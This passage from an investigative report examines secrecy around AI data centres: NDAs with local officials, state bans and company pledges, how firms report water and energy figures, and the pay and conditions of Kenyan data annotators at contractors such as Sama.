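Each source has gaps. Permit files omit projects that have not applied for a permit, which is when an NDA protects them best. Private developers need not publish investor presentations, and many counties have no reporter at their meetings. The list may also include projects that nobody will build, since some developers advertise a site hoping to attract a tenant.

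The satellite images Epoch AI uses can show whether construction has started and roughly how big the buildings are, but not who rents the chips inside. They also show no sign of a project until someone clears the land. Both trackers can therefore identify a site well before it opens, but probably not before the first council votes.

Reporters have had more success at that early stage by asking for the NDAs, which are often public records. The Gulf States Newsroom and Type Investigations requested and obtained at least 54 that Louisiana's elected officials had signed since early 2024, for various kinds of projects. This approach only works if somebody suspects that an agreement exists. Type Investigations (2026) reports that one resident asked her mayor, state senators and representatives about Amazon's $12 billion project around Shreveport before the company announced it in February 2026.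 All of them had signed NDAs, and none gave her an answer.

### What the states have tried to ban

According to *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (Miller, 2026), lawmakers in more than a dozen states introduced bills against data-centre non-disclosure agreements, but only Delaware's had cleared a legislature by 21 August 2026. Business groups opposed many of the other bills.

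| State | What the measure does | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware | Bans NDAs by state agencies, counties and municipalities on data centres of 100 megawatts or more | Passed both chambers, June 2026 |
| Florida | An earlier text banned such NDAs, but the final law does not | Signed without the ban |
| New Jersey | Would bar NDAs that keep proposed data centres out of public review | Passed the Senate, October 2026 |
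| North Dakota | Would have banned NDAs on data centres and industrial projects | Failed in the Senate, September 2026 |
| Pennsylvania | An executive order bans NDAs by agencies under the governor | Signed, August 2026 |

The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 312* (2026) applies to planned and existing data centres that use, or could use, at least 100 megawatts. Its official synopsis mentions no penalty and no exception for trade secrets. The House passed it 37 to 3 on 24 June, and LegiScan's *DE SB312* (2026) lists it as enrolled, the stage before a governor's signature. According to the local broadcaster WBOC, the bill's definition of a data centre covers places used mainly to store, process or transmit digital data, so a factory developer could still negotiate in secret.

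North Dakota's bill had stronger enforcement. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 2406* (2026), in a proposed text dated 1 September, would have made any prohibited NDA void. Developers would have had to declare under penalty of perjury that they had not signed one, and an agency could not have given a violator a permit, a zoning approval or a tax break. The agency would have faced a fine of up to $1,000 for each violation. Losing a permit would matter far more to a billion-dollar project than a fine of that size.

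The text also made a large exception for information that state law already treated as confidential or exempt from disclosure, which agencies could still have covered with NDAs. The ban would therefore have been only as strong as the state's records law. News From The States reported that Governor Kelly Armstrong argued this law already stops officials from signing NDAs, though he acknowledged a debate about enforcement. Padora's experience in Pennsylvania suggests that enforcement matters, because an official may obey an agreement that a court would not uphold. The North Dakota Senate rejected the bill days later, according to *Bill banning data center & industrial project NDAs falls* (Erickson, 2026).

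Florida gave companies more protection than its governor wanted. The Florida Senate's *CS for CS for SB 484* (2026) would have prohibited agencies from signing NDAs that keep information from the public. The House would not accept a bill that strict, and the final law lets companies keep their plans to expand or move in the state confidential for a year, according to Route Fifty's *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers* (2026). In Beaver Dam, a year of confidentiality starting from the NDA would have covered both council votes. The bill's sponsor, Bryan Avila, told the Miami Herald that NDAs raise "potential constitutional questions" and that he would take up the issue again next session.

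New Jersey's Senate passed its ban, S-4304, in late October, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Senate passes bill to ban secrecy agreements in data center approvals* (2026).

Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, issued an order on 18 August, without the legislature, that set stricter environmental and transparency standards for new data centres, according to Spotlight PA's *Bad actors can still skirt Shapiro's new data center rules* (2026). The order bans NDAs for cabinet members like Siger, but not for the townships and counties that decide on zoning. A separate bill, which the state House passed by 171 votes to 31, would limit a tax exemption to data centres that pledge not to use NDAs. This would give developers a financial reason to avoid NDAs with local governments too, but in August the bill was still in a Senate committee.

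A ban can fail to cover some agreements if it defines public bodies too narrowly. Beaver Dam's NDA was with a quasi-governmental nonprofit, not the city. North Dakota's text covered anyone acting on behalf of the state or a local government, which probably would have included such a body. Delaware's synopsis lists only agencies, counties and municipalities. A Minnesota bill that a House committee approved in March addresses consultants as well as staff and elected officials, according to the League of Minnesota Cities' *Lawmakers Consider Limits on Local Government Use of Nondisclosure Agreements*.

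Officials can also keep a project quiet without signing anything. In DeForest, Wisconsin, emails show that village staff were working with the developer QTS from March 2025, seven months before the public announcement. Wisconsin Watch does not list the village among those that signed an NDA. Because a ban on NDAs does not require officials to disclose projects, Noël's paper also calls for public notice whenever a local government acts on a data-centre application, including a rezoning or tax break.

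### OpenAI's pledge of 5 November

OpenAI promised in November 2026 to stop using NDAs with local officials. Two days earlier, Democrats had won both houses of Congress in midterm elections, on a campaign that backed curbs on data centres (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*). Voters also approved dozens of ballot measures to limit AI infrastructure. OpenAI said it had been working on the pledges before the vote (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI says it will protect local resources*). In an August letter to Texas, OpenAI (2026) had already promised timely information on electricity, water and public incentives, which gives that claim some support.

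The new commitments, which OpenAI's *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure* calls a National Community Compact, go further. OpenAI will publish construction plans and noise projections before it starts building a data centre. It will publish the terms for each site in a "local compact", provide annual updates once work begins and appoint a local contact for questions. It also wants lawmakers to limit developers' use of NDAs.

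Instead of NDAs, OpenAI will seek only "narrow protections" for security information, trade secrets, and "proprietary or competitively sensitive information". The last category may be broad. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, defends existing NDAs as protecting "competitive interest", and says that even a company's interest in a particular site reveals its business plan. If "competitively sensitive" is read that way, OpenAI could keep its promise and still ask officials to hide its name. The pledge would be much stronger if it listed facts that the exception can never cover, such as who will use the data centre and how much power and water it is expected to need.

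This part of the promise would also let OpenAI publish its plans after a council had made its main decisions, because zoning and tax votes usually come before construction. Publishing before the first vote would give residents information to use at a hearing.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's pledge on NDAs binds its partners. Its commitment to pay for electricity covers future American campuses that it "owns and operates", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026). If the NDA pledge has the same limit, it would exclude a campus like Abilene, where Crusoe built the data centre and Oracle owns the chips. OpenAI's proposed industry rules would protect residents regardless of who builds, but only if lawmakers adopt them.

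OpenAI has promised an annual report on local hiring, community investment, water use and energy use for a project in Pike County, Ohio, that its partner SB Energy is developing. It could similarly ban NDAs in its leases at sites developed by other companies, which would bind landlords and developers who never signed the November pledge. A developer that had not yet found a tenant could still sign an NDA.

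OpenAI's commitments, as Deutscher describes them, include no outside auditor and no penalty for breaking them. Reporters can check the promise on NDAs more easily than most corporate promises, because they can ask a town for any agreement it has signed, though they would have to ask about the partners' holding companies as well as OpenAI. The noise projections are harder to test, since somebody would have to measure the noise after the site opens and compare it with the projections.

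### What the other companies have promised

Microsoft has pledged to stop using NDAs with local governments, and in mid-2026 Noël wrote that no other major technology company had done the same. Microsoft had previously signed an NDA with the city of Kenosha, Wisconsin, in May 2024.

Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic do not appear to have made an equivalent promise. Noël names the first three, along with xAI, among the companies that put public officials under NDAs. Amazon and the developer Beale Infrastructure spent nearly two years negotiating a $3.6 billion campus in Tucson, Arizona, under such agreements. On the same day as OpenAI's announcement, Google promised instead to pay for the electricity and grid upgrades at a new data centre in Wyoming. Anthropic's February pledge also concerns electricity prices. Promises to cover costs are valuable to households, but they do not commit companies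 to disclosing who plans to build a data centre.

Some companies may be changing their practice without a public pledge. *To NDA Or Not To NDA Your Data Center Proposal?* (Innis, 2026) reported in May that some in the industry were reconsidering their standard NDAs because of local anger.

### Testing the reasons for secrecy

Companies most often defend secrecy by pointing to land prices. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition says prices can change if people know a certain company is looking at a site. This is plausible, though any saving for the buyer is a loss for the local landowner selling the site. The argument also stops applying once the buyer has secured the land. Padora said everyone knew about Amazon once it had bought its site and the deed was on record, whereas Meta did not confirm its role in Beaver Dam until ten months after the city announced a data centre.

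Braun argues that a company does not want competitors to know where it is investing or how quickly. But secrecy is less effective against competitors than it seems, because they can subscribe to Cleanview's tracker or pay their own staff to read permits. A local resident, such as a beekeeper in Boyce, is much less likely to do either. Microsoft's decision to give up NDAs also suggests that a large company can withstand the competitive disadvantage of disclosure.

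Security is a good reason to withhold details such as the layout of alarms and access controls, but a poor reason to hide the owner's name, since Microsoft publicises its Fairwater sites and xAI publicises Colossus.

Wes Cummins, the chief executive of Applied Digital, gives a less familiar reason for NDAs. His company's shares trade publicly, so news of a campus can move the price, and an official who traded on it could break insider-trading law without realising. The NDA makes officials aware of that risk. But announcing the campus would also remove the risk, because the information would no longer be private. Cummins said he would love to get away from NDAs because "it just feels sneaky to people".

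Susan Bourgeois, who runs Louisiana's economic development agency, defends NDAs as a way of bringing more people into the talks. Without them, she said, "our work, frankly, just doesn't happen". But Kenny Havard, the president of West Feliciana Parish, Louisiana, chose not to sign NDAs for River Bend, the parish's $10 billion data-centre campus. The parish posted the land appraisals, the water and power agreements, and its full contract with the company on its website. The case shows that a very large project can go ahead without NDAs, though not that disclosure would never drive one away. Havard would still accept NDAs where a company shares truly proprietary information, which is a narrower exception than OpenAI's.

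Secrecy also helps companies bargain. A developer seeking the best deal from several parishes knows every offer, but each parish may know only its own. Companies seldom mention this advantage, but it would explain why they want tax incentives kept confidential even after they have chosen a site.

### Whether earlier disclosure has changed a project

Most of the evidence is about stopping projects. After Talen's plans for Anthony Township became known, county officials repeatedly voted against rezoning the land. Opponents also defeated a proposal in Caledonia, Wisconsin. These results help explain why developers prefer secrecy but do not show that residents who know more get a better data centre.

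Menomonie, Wisconsin, signed an NDA in February 2024 with Balloonist, which had also approached Beaver Dam. Two months later, the city council redefined "warehousing" in a land-use ordinance to include data centres. The city announced the $1.6 billion proposal only in July 2025, and the mayor put it on hold that September. In January 2026, the council reversed that change and adopted zoning rules written for data centres. Publicity changed the city's rules for future developers but did not lead to a revised version of the original project.

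West Feliciana Parish published the tax incentives and utility agreements, so residents could see them, but residents are still worried about water, power and noise. Nothing indicates that publishing the terms got the parish a better deal.

Testing whether secrecy leaves towns worse off would require comparing the terms of projects negotiated openly with those negotiated in secret. Researchers have few contracts to compare, and the secrecy itself hides much of the evidence. *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements* describes a search by the Federation of American Scientists for contracts in which developers promise benefits to a town. The agreements were difficult to find, and many had been negotiated under NDAs.

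## Energy and water figures: published averages and withheld site data

Even if an NDA kept a data centre secret while it was being planned, people nearby can see it once it is built, but they cannot see how much electricity and water it uses. The large cloud companies publish these figures mostly as averages or company-wide totals. Even when the figures are accurate, a town can be unable to tell from them whether its own aquifer is at risk.

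### Amazon's two water totals

In November 2022 Amazon's cloud division, AWS, promised to be "water positive" by 2030, meaning it would return more water to communities than its data centres use. Staff had written a strategy memo for the launch a month earlier. SourceMaterial's *Amazon strategised about keeping water use secret* (2025), an investigation with the Guardian, describes a leaked copy.

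The memo distinguished primary water use, at the data centres themselves, from secondary use, at the power plants that supply their electricity. It projected primary use of 7.7 billion gallons a year by 2030, or 4.9 billion with hoped-for efficiency savings. According to the memo, counting secondary use "would double the size and budget" of the campaign, which implies a total of roughly 15 billion gallons. The memo used the primary figure, partly because customers and the media were paying no attention to the water used for electricity.

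They also advised against publishing the smaller figure. They called disclosure "a one-way door", to be used only if the lack of data undermined the programme or regulators required it. They foresaw the headline "Amazon hides its water consumption".

Amazon spokeswoman Margaret Callahan called the memo "obsolete" and said it misrepresented the company's current strategy, but declined to say which parts were out of date. She added that other companies don't count secondary water use either. That is largely true, since Meta is the only company that reports indirect use, according to a study Latitude Media cites. But Shaolei Ren, who studies computing's water use at the University of California, Riverside, told SourceMaterial that environmental scientists normally count both direct and indirect use.

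Amazon does not decide how a utility cools its power plants, which is a fair reason to report the water used there separately from the water used on site. It is a weaker reason to leave out the power plants' water, because a data centre's designers choose how the site is cooled. Air cooling uses less water on site than evaporative cooling but more electricity, so a company that counts only on-site use can improve its figure by moving some of its water use to a power plant.

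The memo also raises doubts about the "returned" water. AWS planned to spend $109 million on projects such as helping utilities find leaks, but it would have spent about half of that anyway, to comply with regulations or secure water for its own operations. Callahan said the spending was voluntary.

### What Amazon's average leaves out

Amazon published its first water total in June 2026. The *2025 AWS Summary* reports that its data centres withdrew 9.4 billion litres (2.5 billion gallons) in 2025. That is less than a third of the memo's projection for 2030, which gives some support to Callahan's claim that the memo was obsolete. The new total still covers only primary use.

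The leak may have contributed to this change, but Amazon was also facing growing local opposition to data centres. Brandon Oyer, who manages energy and water for AWS in the Americas, acknowledged to Latitude Media that people were demanding more transparency. In October Amazon went further and promised to publish its energy and water use every year (Capelouto, 2026, *Amazon launches new data center commitments*).

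On the same day, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, wrote that an average Amazon data centre uses less than 13,000 gallons of water a day, about as much as 42 American households (Garman (2026), in *The race our nation can’t afford to lose*). He was answering a common claim that a typical data centre uses five million gallons a day. Garman is right that the industry's water use is small nationally. Even if direct use by American data centres nearly doubles to 33 billion gallons by 2028, as the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected, it will be about 1% of the water Americans put on their lawns.

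However, the average can be a poor guide to water use in a particular town. The average and the annual total together imply more than 500 data centres. Amazon uses no cooling water in some dry regions, including India and the Middle East, so other sites must use more than the average. In 2025, 22% of water withdrawals at the data centres Amazon owns or leases were in regions of high or extremely high water stress, but the company doesn't say how much each site took.

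The average also spreads a year's water evenly over 365 days. Oyer said Amazon evaporates water for less than 10% of the year, on the hottest days. If an average site used all its water on a tenth of the days, its use on those days would be

13,000 × 365 ÷ 36.5 = 130,000 gallons a day.

A real site would also use some water on other days, but a utility has to plan for the peak, and its other customers are likely to need the most water on the hottest days too.

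Oyer prefers to judge data centres by water used per unit of electricity and called total volumes "just big numbers". Amazon's figure on that measure fell by 20% in 2025, from 0.15 to 0.12 litres per kilowatt-hour, but withdrawals at the sites it owns and operates fell by only 2%, according to Quartz (2026). If those sites improved as much as the whole fleet, their computing equipment used about 23% more electricity than the year before (0.98 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.23), and that growth cancelled most of the water savings from better efficiency.

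### The energy behind one prompt

AI companies have also published figures for a single chatbot query. In August 2025 Google estimated that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours of energy and 0.26 millilitres of water, and emitted 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier said that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours and about 0.3 millilitres of water.

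Google's figure is much better documented than OpenAI's. Google's researchers measured the computers that serve Gemini and included machines that sit idle in case demand rises. The AI chips account for 58% of the energy, processors and memory for 24%, and spare capacity and the building's overheads for the remaining 18%, according to Mytton's *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*. OpenAI published no method, as the United Nations University noted, and did not define an "average query".

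| | Google, Gemini | OpenAI, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Median text prompt | "Average query", undefined |
| Energy | 0.24 watt-hours | 0.34 watt-hours |
| Idle machines and building overheads | Included | Not stated |
| Training | Excluded | Excluded |
| Water at power plants | Excluded | Excluded |
| Total number of queries | Not given | Not given |

Google's choice of the median matters because a few demanding prompts can use most of the energy. If five prompts use 0.1, 0.2, 0.24, 0.3 and 10 watt-hours, the median is 0.24 but the mean is about 2.2. Total energy use is the mean multiplied by the number of prompts, so it can't be calculated from the median. Gemini's real distribution is unknown, but prompts that generate images or analyse large amounts of data use considerably more energy than the median text prompt, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI’s power drain* (2025).

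Google's water and carbon figures also depend on company averages. Google estimated water use by multiplying a prompt's energy by about 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour, so the estimate is the same wherever Google processes the prompt. The carbon figure is market-based. At the average American grid rate of 369 grams per kilowatt-hour, 0.24 watt-hours would produce about 0.09 grams, three times Google's figure.

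Estimates can vary widely depending on what they include. Mistral reported 45 millilitres of water for a response of 400 tokens (a few hundred words), according to waterlens' *AI Water Transparency Report* (2026), a tracker of AI companies' environmental disclosures. That is more than 170 times Google's figure. But Mistral based its estimate on a life-cycle analysis, which is meant to count effects well beyond a data centre's cooling, so the comparison does not show that its model uses 170 times as much water as Google's.

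Even an accurate figure per prompt is a poor guide to a company's total electricity use. One billion median Gemini prompts a day would use 240 megawatt-hours, an average draw of 10 megawatts. That is about 1% of the power of the computing equipment at OpenAI's Abilene campus. Most of an AI company's electricity may therefore go to training, video, software agents and other work that the median text prompt does not represent.

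Now suppose energy per prompt falls by half while the number of prompts triples:

- Before: 1 billion × 0.24 watt-hours = 240 megawatt-hours a day.
- After: 3 billion × 0.12 watt-hours = 360 megawatt-hours a day.

A company can truthfully announce that each prompt uses half as much energy even when its total energy use has risen by 50%. Google shows a similar pattern on a different scale. Energy per median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, according to the United Nations University's *AI's Environmental Cost, Made Visible*. But the whole company's electricity use rose by 27% in 2024 and by 37% in 2025, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). Google does not publish how much of that growth came from Gemini.

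### What each company reports

The four large cloud and technology companies publish far more energy and water data than the three developers that focus mainly on AI. The table combines waterlens' survey from March 2026 with later disclosures.

| Company | Company-wide totals | Figures by site | Figures for AI | Location-based and market-based emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Energy and water | Water, by municipality | Median Gemini prompt | Both |
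| Microsoft | Energy and water | None | None | Both |
| Meta | Energy and water, including indirect water | Water, by municipality | Emissions from training Llama 4 | Both |
| Amazon | Water; annual energy figures promised | None, though it has given some regional results | None | Both, but one only in a footnote |
| OpenAI | None | None; a report on one Ohio project promised | Average ChatGPT query | Neither |
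| Anthropic | None | None | None | Neither |
| xAI | None | None | None | Neither |

Google and Meta show that a company can publish water use by town and stay competitive. However, according to Latitude Media, they publish the figures only after a data centre has started operating, which is too late for the original planning decision. Amazon is more selective about the regional results it publishes. For example, Trellis' *Behind Amazon’s industry-leading water efficiency score* reports a 42% cut in water use in Northern Virginia, Amazon's largest data-centre region.

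None of the four companies discloses what share of its total energy or water goes to AI. For Anthropic and OpenAI, a company total would be close to an AI total, so publishing one would be especially informative. Both depend on their suppliers for data, which only partly excuses the omission. AWS gives its customers emissions estimates by region and service, and Amazon names both developers as customers, so they could at least publish the estimates for their work on AWS. When Anthropic withheld its environmental figures from the Stanford index, it described them as proprietary rather than unavailable.

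xAI has less of an excuse because it runs its own data centres. Environmental groups put the water use of its Colossus site in Memphis at about 1.3 million gallons a day, according to waterlens, but xAI has not published a figure. It is building an $80 million plant to supply the site with treated wastewater instead of water from the aquifer.

### Emissions in the table and in the footnote

Amazon's figures show how much the choice of accounting method can matter. The main emissions table of its 2025 sustainability report lists 3.74 million tonnes from purchased electricity, using the market-based method. The location-based figure, 21.82 million tonnes, appears in a footnote to Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* on the company's emissions. Using it would raise Amazon's total footprint 22%, from 80.85 million to about 98.9 million tonnes.

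Amazon also says it matched 100% of its electricity with renewable energy. To calculate this, it adds the renewable energy already on the grids it uses to the output of projects it has supported, and divides the sum by its total consumption. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* on renewable energy notes that some of the energy may come from other locations. SourceMaterial reported in November 2025 that soaring electricity demand had kept ageing coal plants open in Mumbai, where Amazon has 16 data centres.

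Google's reported emissions from purchased electricity fell by 3% in 2025 even though it used 37% more electricity, according to ESG Dive. Over the same period, the carbon-free share of its electricity slipped from 66% to about 65%, which means it used roughly 41% more electricity that was not carbon-free. If the total was 100 units in 2024, that portion rose from 34 units to 35% of 137, or about 48. Google estimates in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* that without its clean-energy purchases and other measures, the footprint covered by its climate goal would have been five times as large.

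Targets can have the same weakness as averages. In November 2026 Amazon set a goal to cut emissions per unit of electricity by 65% between 2019 and 2030 (Hurst, 2026, *Amazon sets goal to cut electricity carbon intensity 65% by 2030*). Even if Amazon met this goal, its total emissions from electricity would rise if its consumption grew to more than 2.9 times its 2019 level (1 ÷ 0.35). Google's electricity use has already reached about 3.5 times its 2019 level. With the same growth, Amazon could meet its goal and emit 22% more from electricity than in 2019.

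### Site reports that stay confidential in Europe

The European Union requires data centres to report the site-level figures that most companies withhold. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and a more detailed regulation that the European Commission adopted in March 2024 cover data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, including sites far smaller than an AI campus. Every year, operators must submit each site's electricity use, water use (with drinking water listed separately), renewable energy and reused waste heat, among other figures, to a European database.

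The directive requires member states to make operators publish information about their data centres, except for trade secrets. But the 2024 regulation treats all figures for individual data centres in the European database as commercially confidential, so the public version gives only totals and averages for each country and for the EU as a whole. A resident near a data centre outside Dublin can use the database to find figures for Ireland, but not for that data centre.

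Operators have some reason to keep a site's electricity use confidential, since it can help competitors estimate the site's computing capacity. Secrecy about water use by town is harder to justify, because Google and Meta already publish those figures. A narrower exception could have protected electricity figures and left water figures public.

Under the scheme, an operator that refuses to publish its water use can no longer plausibly claim never to have measured it, as a firm in Dye's model could. But this helps only if residents or journalists know about the duty and ask for the figures.

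In 2025, California's legislature passed AB 93, which would have made data centres report their water use to their water suppliers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A 2023 state law, SB 253, was designed to make companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue publish their emissions, starting in 2026 with direct emissions and those from purchased electricity. It applies to private companies that do business in California, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both large enough to qualify. But many of the emissions from rented computers would probably count as supply-chain emissions, which the law was to cover from 2027. The law also requires only company-wide emissions totals, not water figures or a breakdown by site.

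### What followed publication in The Dalles

The public rarely obtains a single site's water figures against the wishes of the local government, but it did in The Dalles, a small city on the Columbia River in Oregon. Google has run data centres there since 2006. In 2021 a reporter at The Oregonian asked the city for records of the data centres' water use. The city refused, saying the figures were a trade secret. When the county's district attorney ordered their release, the city sued the newspaper to block it, and Google helped pay the city's legal costs.

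The city settled in December 2022 and released the records, which showed that Google had used about 355 million gallons in 2021. That was more than a quarter of all the water the city supplied, and Google's use had nearly tripled in five years. It averaged almost a million gallons a day, about 75 times the average Garman gives for an Amazon data centre. A Google campus with several buildings is not directly comparable with a single Amazon data centre, but the difference shows why a city cannot plan its water supply from an industry average.

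The records were released after the city council had made the main decision, and their release did not undo it. In November 2021, the council approved an agreement to supply water to further Google data centres, and Google agreed to pay for nearly $30 million of improvements to the water system. The council may have had good reasons, since the deal gave the city new infrastructure, but residents had to judge it without knowing how much water Google already used.

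Around the time of the settlement, Google said it would publish water use for its data centres elsewhere, and it now does so for every municipality where it operates them. The timing suggests that the dispute helped to change its policy, although Google was also facing questions about water in other towns. There is less sign that publication reduced consumption, as Google's company-wide water use rose by 34% in 2025, to 10.9 billion gallons.

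## Contractors who supply human labour for training

Working conditions are harder to measure than water or electricity use, and the people who prepare training data often work for a company two or three contracts removed from the developer. That distance gives developers the kind of excuse Dye described, but only a partial one, since they commission the work and agree the price.

### The work and the chain of employers

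Annotators label examples so that a model can learn from them. Ephantus Kanyugi, who has labelled images in Kenya since 2018, told AFP (2025) that annotators have to zoom in on the wounds of dead people and outline them. Raters score or rewrite a chatbot's answers, and the developer uses their judgements to improve the model. Other workers read violent or sexual text and sort it into categories. Engineers use the sorted examples to train a classifier, a separate model that detects similar text.

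Content moderators, who remove harmful posts from platforms such as Facebook, see much of the same material as some workers who label AI training data, and some contractors have supplied both kinds of worker. The two jobs are easy to confuse in Kenya, where the best-known lawsuits concern moderation for Facebook, not the training of ChatGPT.

AI companies can obtain human labour through several layers of contractors. Google pays GlobalLogic, a company owned by Hitachi, to rate the answers of its Gemini chatbot. GlobalLogic employs some raters directly and others through staffing agencies. Raters said direct hires earned $28 to $32 an hour and agency workers $18 to $22, according to Particle News' *GlobalLogic cuts over 200 AI raters on Google projects*, a summary of reporting by Wired.

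Scale AI, another American contractor, has used a platform called Remotasks, where people sign up online and earn a fee for each task. Kenyan workers told CBS News that the platform sometimes closed their accounts just before payday for supposed violations of its policies, and that they had no way to complain. The company said it had paid for all work that followed its guidelines.

### What OpenAI bought from Sama

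Sama, a San Francisco company, advertised itself as an ethical supplier of AI data. By late 2021 OpenAI had signed three contracts with it worth about $200,000 in total, according to the Kenyan outlet Business Today. Starting that November, OpenAI sent passages describing child sexual abuse, murder, suicide, torture and incest, and Sama's staff in Nairobi labelled them for the filter that would keep such text out of ChatGPT.

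TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* revealed on 18 January 2023 that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers supplied by Sama. The article drew on payslips, internal documents and interviews with four workers. OpenAI does not appear to have named Sama publicly before then. It had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, while the workers took home between $1.32 and $2. Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think* puts Sama's rate at six to nine times the workers' pay.

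Part of that gap would have paid for offices, managers and taxes. Sama also disputed the wages, giving a range of $1.46 to $3.74 an hour, according to a Guardian article, *'It's destroyed me completely'*. It said it paid more than double Kenya's minimum wage, according to BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers* (2023). The two ranges overlap, and even Sama's highest figure is less than a third of what OpenAI paid.

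The sums were tiny for OpenAI. If it had spent the whole $200,000 at the hourly rate, it would have bought

200,000 ÷ 12.50 = 16,000 hours.

Paying every worker an extra $2 an hour would have cost $32,000 before tax. By the time the story appeared, OpenAI was reportedly in talks with investors at a valuation of $29 billion, so cost is a poor explanation for the low pay.

One worker told TIME that by Friday "you are disturbed from thinking through that picture". Former annotators later reported post-traumatic stress disorder, depression, insomnia and sexual dysfunction, and said they had received no psychosocial support during the project. These are the workers' own accounts, not the results of a medical study. Allwork.Space's *Graphic Content and Exploitive Wages* (2023) reports that a spokesperson said staff could see licensed therapists at any time. OpenAI said the work was necessary for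 detecting harmful content and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental-health support. But OpenAI had chosen the material, so it knew what the workers would read.

The project ended almost a year before TIME's report. In February 2022 Sama began a pilot for OpenAI that involved images, including some that are illegal under US law, and soon cancelled all its OpenAI work, eight months early. Sama said the images were the reason, but employees heard that the company wanted to avoid more bad press after an earlier TIME investigation into its moderation work for Facebook. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 450* dates the final delivery of labelled text to March 2022.

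The Guardian reported that 51 people had worked on the OpenAI account. Sama offered at least one of them a new role labelling images. But another, Richard Mathenge, said the cancellation left workers without an income while they dealt with "serious trauma".

### A union, a petition and a long lawsuit

In May 2023, 150 workers voted to form the African Content Moderators Union, according to TIME. In July, former ChatGPT annotators asked Kenya's National Assembly to investigate Sama and similar contractors. ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya's 'toxic work' petition* quotes a spokesperson who called the work "challenging" and said OpenAI had its own "ethical and wellness standards" for annotators. The reply did not describe those standards or address the claim that workers had gone without support.

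The main court case, against Meta, was still going on in November 2026. Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* credits TIME reporter Billy Perrigo's earlier story on Facebook's moderators with leading to the lawsuit and the union vote. Court papers from 2024 allege severe PTSD, depression and anxiety among 140 former Sama moderators. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) explains that the case depends on whether Meta can avoid responsibility for people it never formally employed.

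Kenyan law offers annotators little other protection. AFP reported in October 2025 that no Kenyan law regulated data annotation. Kenya's parliament was considering a bill that could limit outsourcing companies' liability for labour violations, and 35 workers had challenged it in court. If the bill passed and the courts accepted Meta's position, injured workers could find it very hard to hold either Meta or the outsourcing company liable.

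### Two audits of Sama

Sama is unusual among labour contractors because outside researchers have audited it twice. In 2023 it invited Fairwork, a research project at Oxford University, to assess its East African offices. Fairwork scores companies out of ten on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. It initially gave Sama zero. Sama then made 24 changes (Fairwork, 2023), including a promise to end unpaid overtime and pay a living wage, and its score rose to 5.

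The follow-up by Fairwork (2025) gave Sama 3 out of 10, a lower score than in 2023, but conditions did not necessarily get worse. Fairwork awarded points for promises in 2023, whereas in 2025 it counted a promise only if Sama had put it into practice. For seven of the 24 promises, it could not confirm that Sama had done so. Sama also refused to let Fairwork visit its offices or run a company-wide survey, so the researchers interviewed 32 workers, found partly through unions and social media. Recruiting this way may attract people with complaints, and Fairwork says the sample was not meant to be representative.

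In response to the second audit, Sama also agreed to count compulsory meetings and wellness sessions as paid time, and to keep new mothers off night shifts for at least five months after maternity leave. It also raised its minimum pay in Kenya by about 2%, to 30,805 shillings ($238) a month. At 45 hours a week, that is about $1.22 an hour, still below independent estimates of a living wage for someone with dependants. Sama had used a recognised method for calculating a living wage but had left out the cost of feeding a worker's family.

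These audits are the best evidence from the industry that scrutiny can improve working conditions, but they have clear limits. Workers told Fairwork that they feared losing their jobs if they spoke up. Sama gave nobody a permanent contract, even after several years, and some workers spent time "benched" between contracts, with no wages or benefits.

The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank that invests in private companies, had also examined Sama. In *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, Vota (2026) argues that the IFC's checks missed the same weakness, the risk that a client would leave.

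### Meta's exit and Sama's closure

In early 2026, reports alleged that Sama's annotators had viewed private footage from Meta's smart glasses, including of people in bathrooms and having sex. Meta paused the work in March and then ended the contract. It said it was ending its work with Sama "because they don't meet our standards", according to The Slop's *Meta walked away. Over 1,000 Kenyan workers lost everything overnight*.

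Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama tried and failed to keep the contract. The layoffs were roughly a third of the Kenyan workforce Fairwork had counted a few months earlier. Workers got six days' notice, according to Shopifreaks' *Sama, a Nairobi-based AI outsourcing firm, laid off more than 1,000* (2026). TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* notes that Sama promised them counselling and help with the transition.

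Seven months later, Sama wrote to creditors that it was winding down and selling its assets (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*).

The timing suggests that clients act more readily on exposure that could lose them customers than on exposure of harm to workers. Moderators had accused Sama and Meta for years of underpaying and traumatising them, and Meta was still giving Sama annotation work in 2026. It stopped working with Sama within weeks of allegations that embarrassed it in front of the people who wear its glasses. In terms of the action cycle, those customers could respond by no longer buying from Meta, but moderators in Nairobi had no comparable way to put pressure on the company.

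### Google's raters

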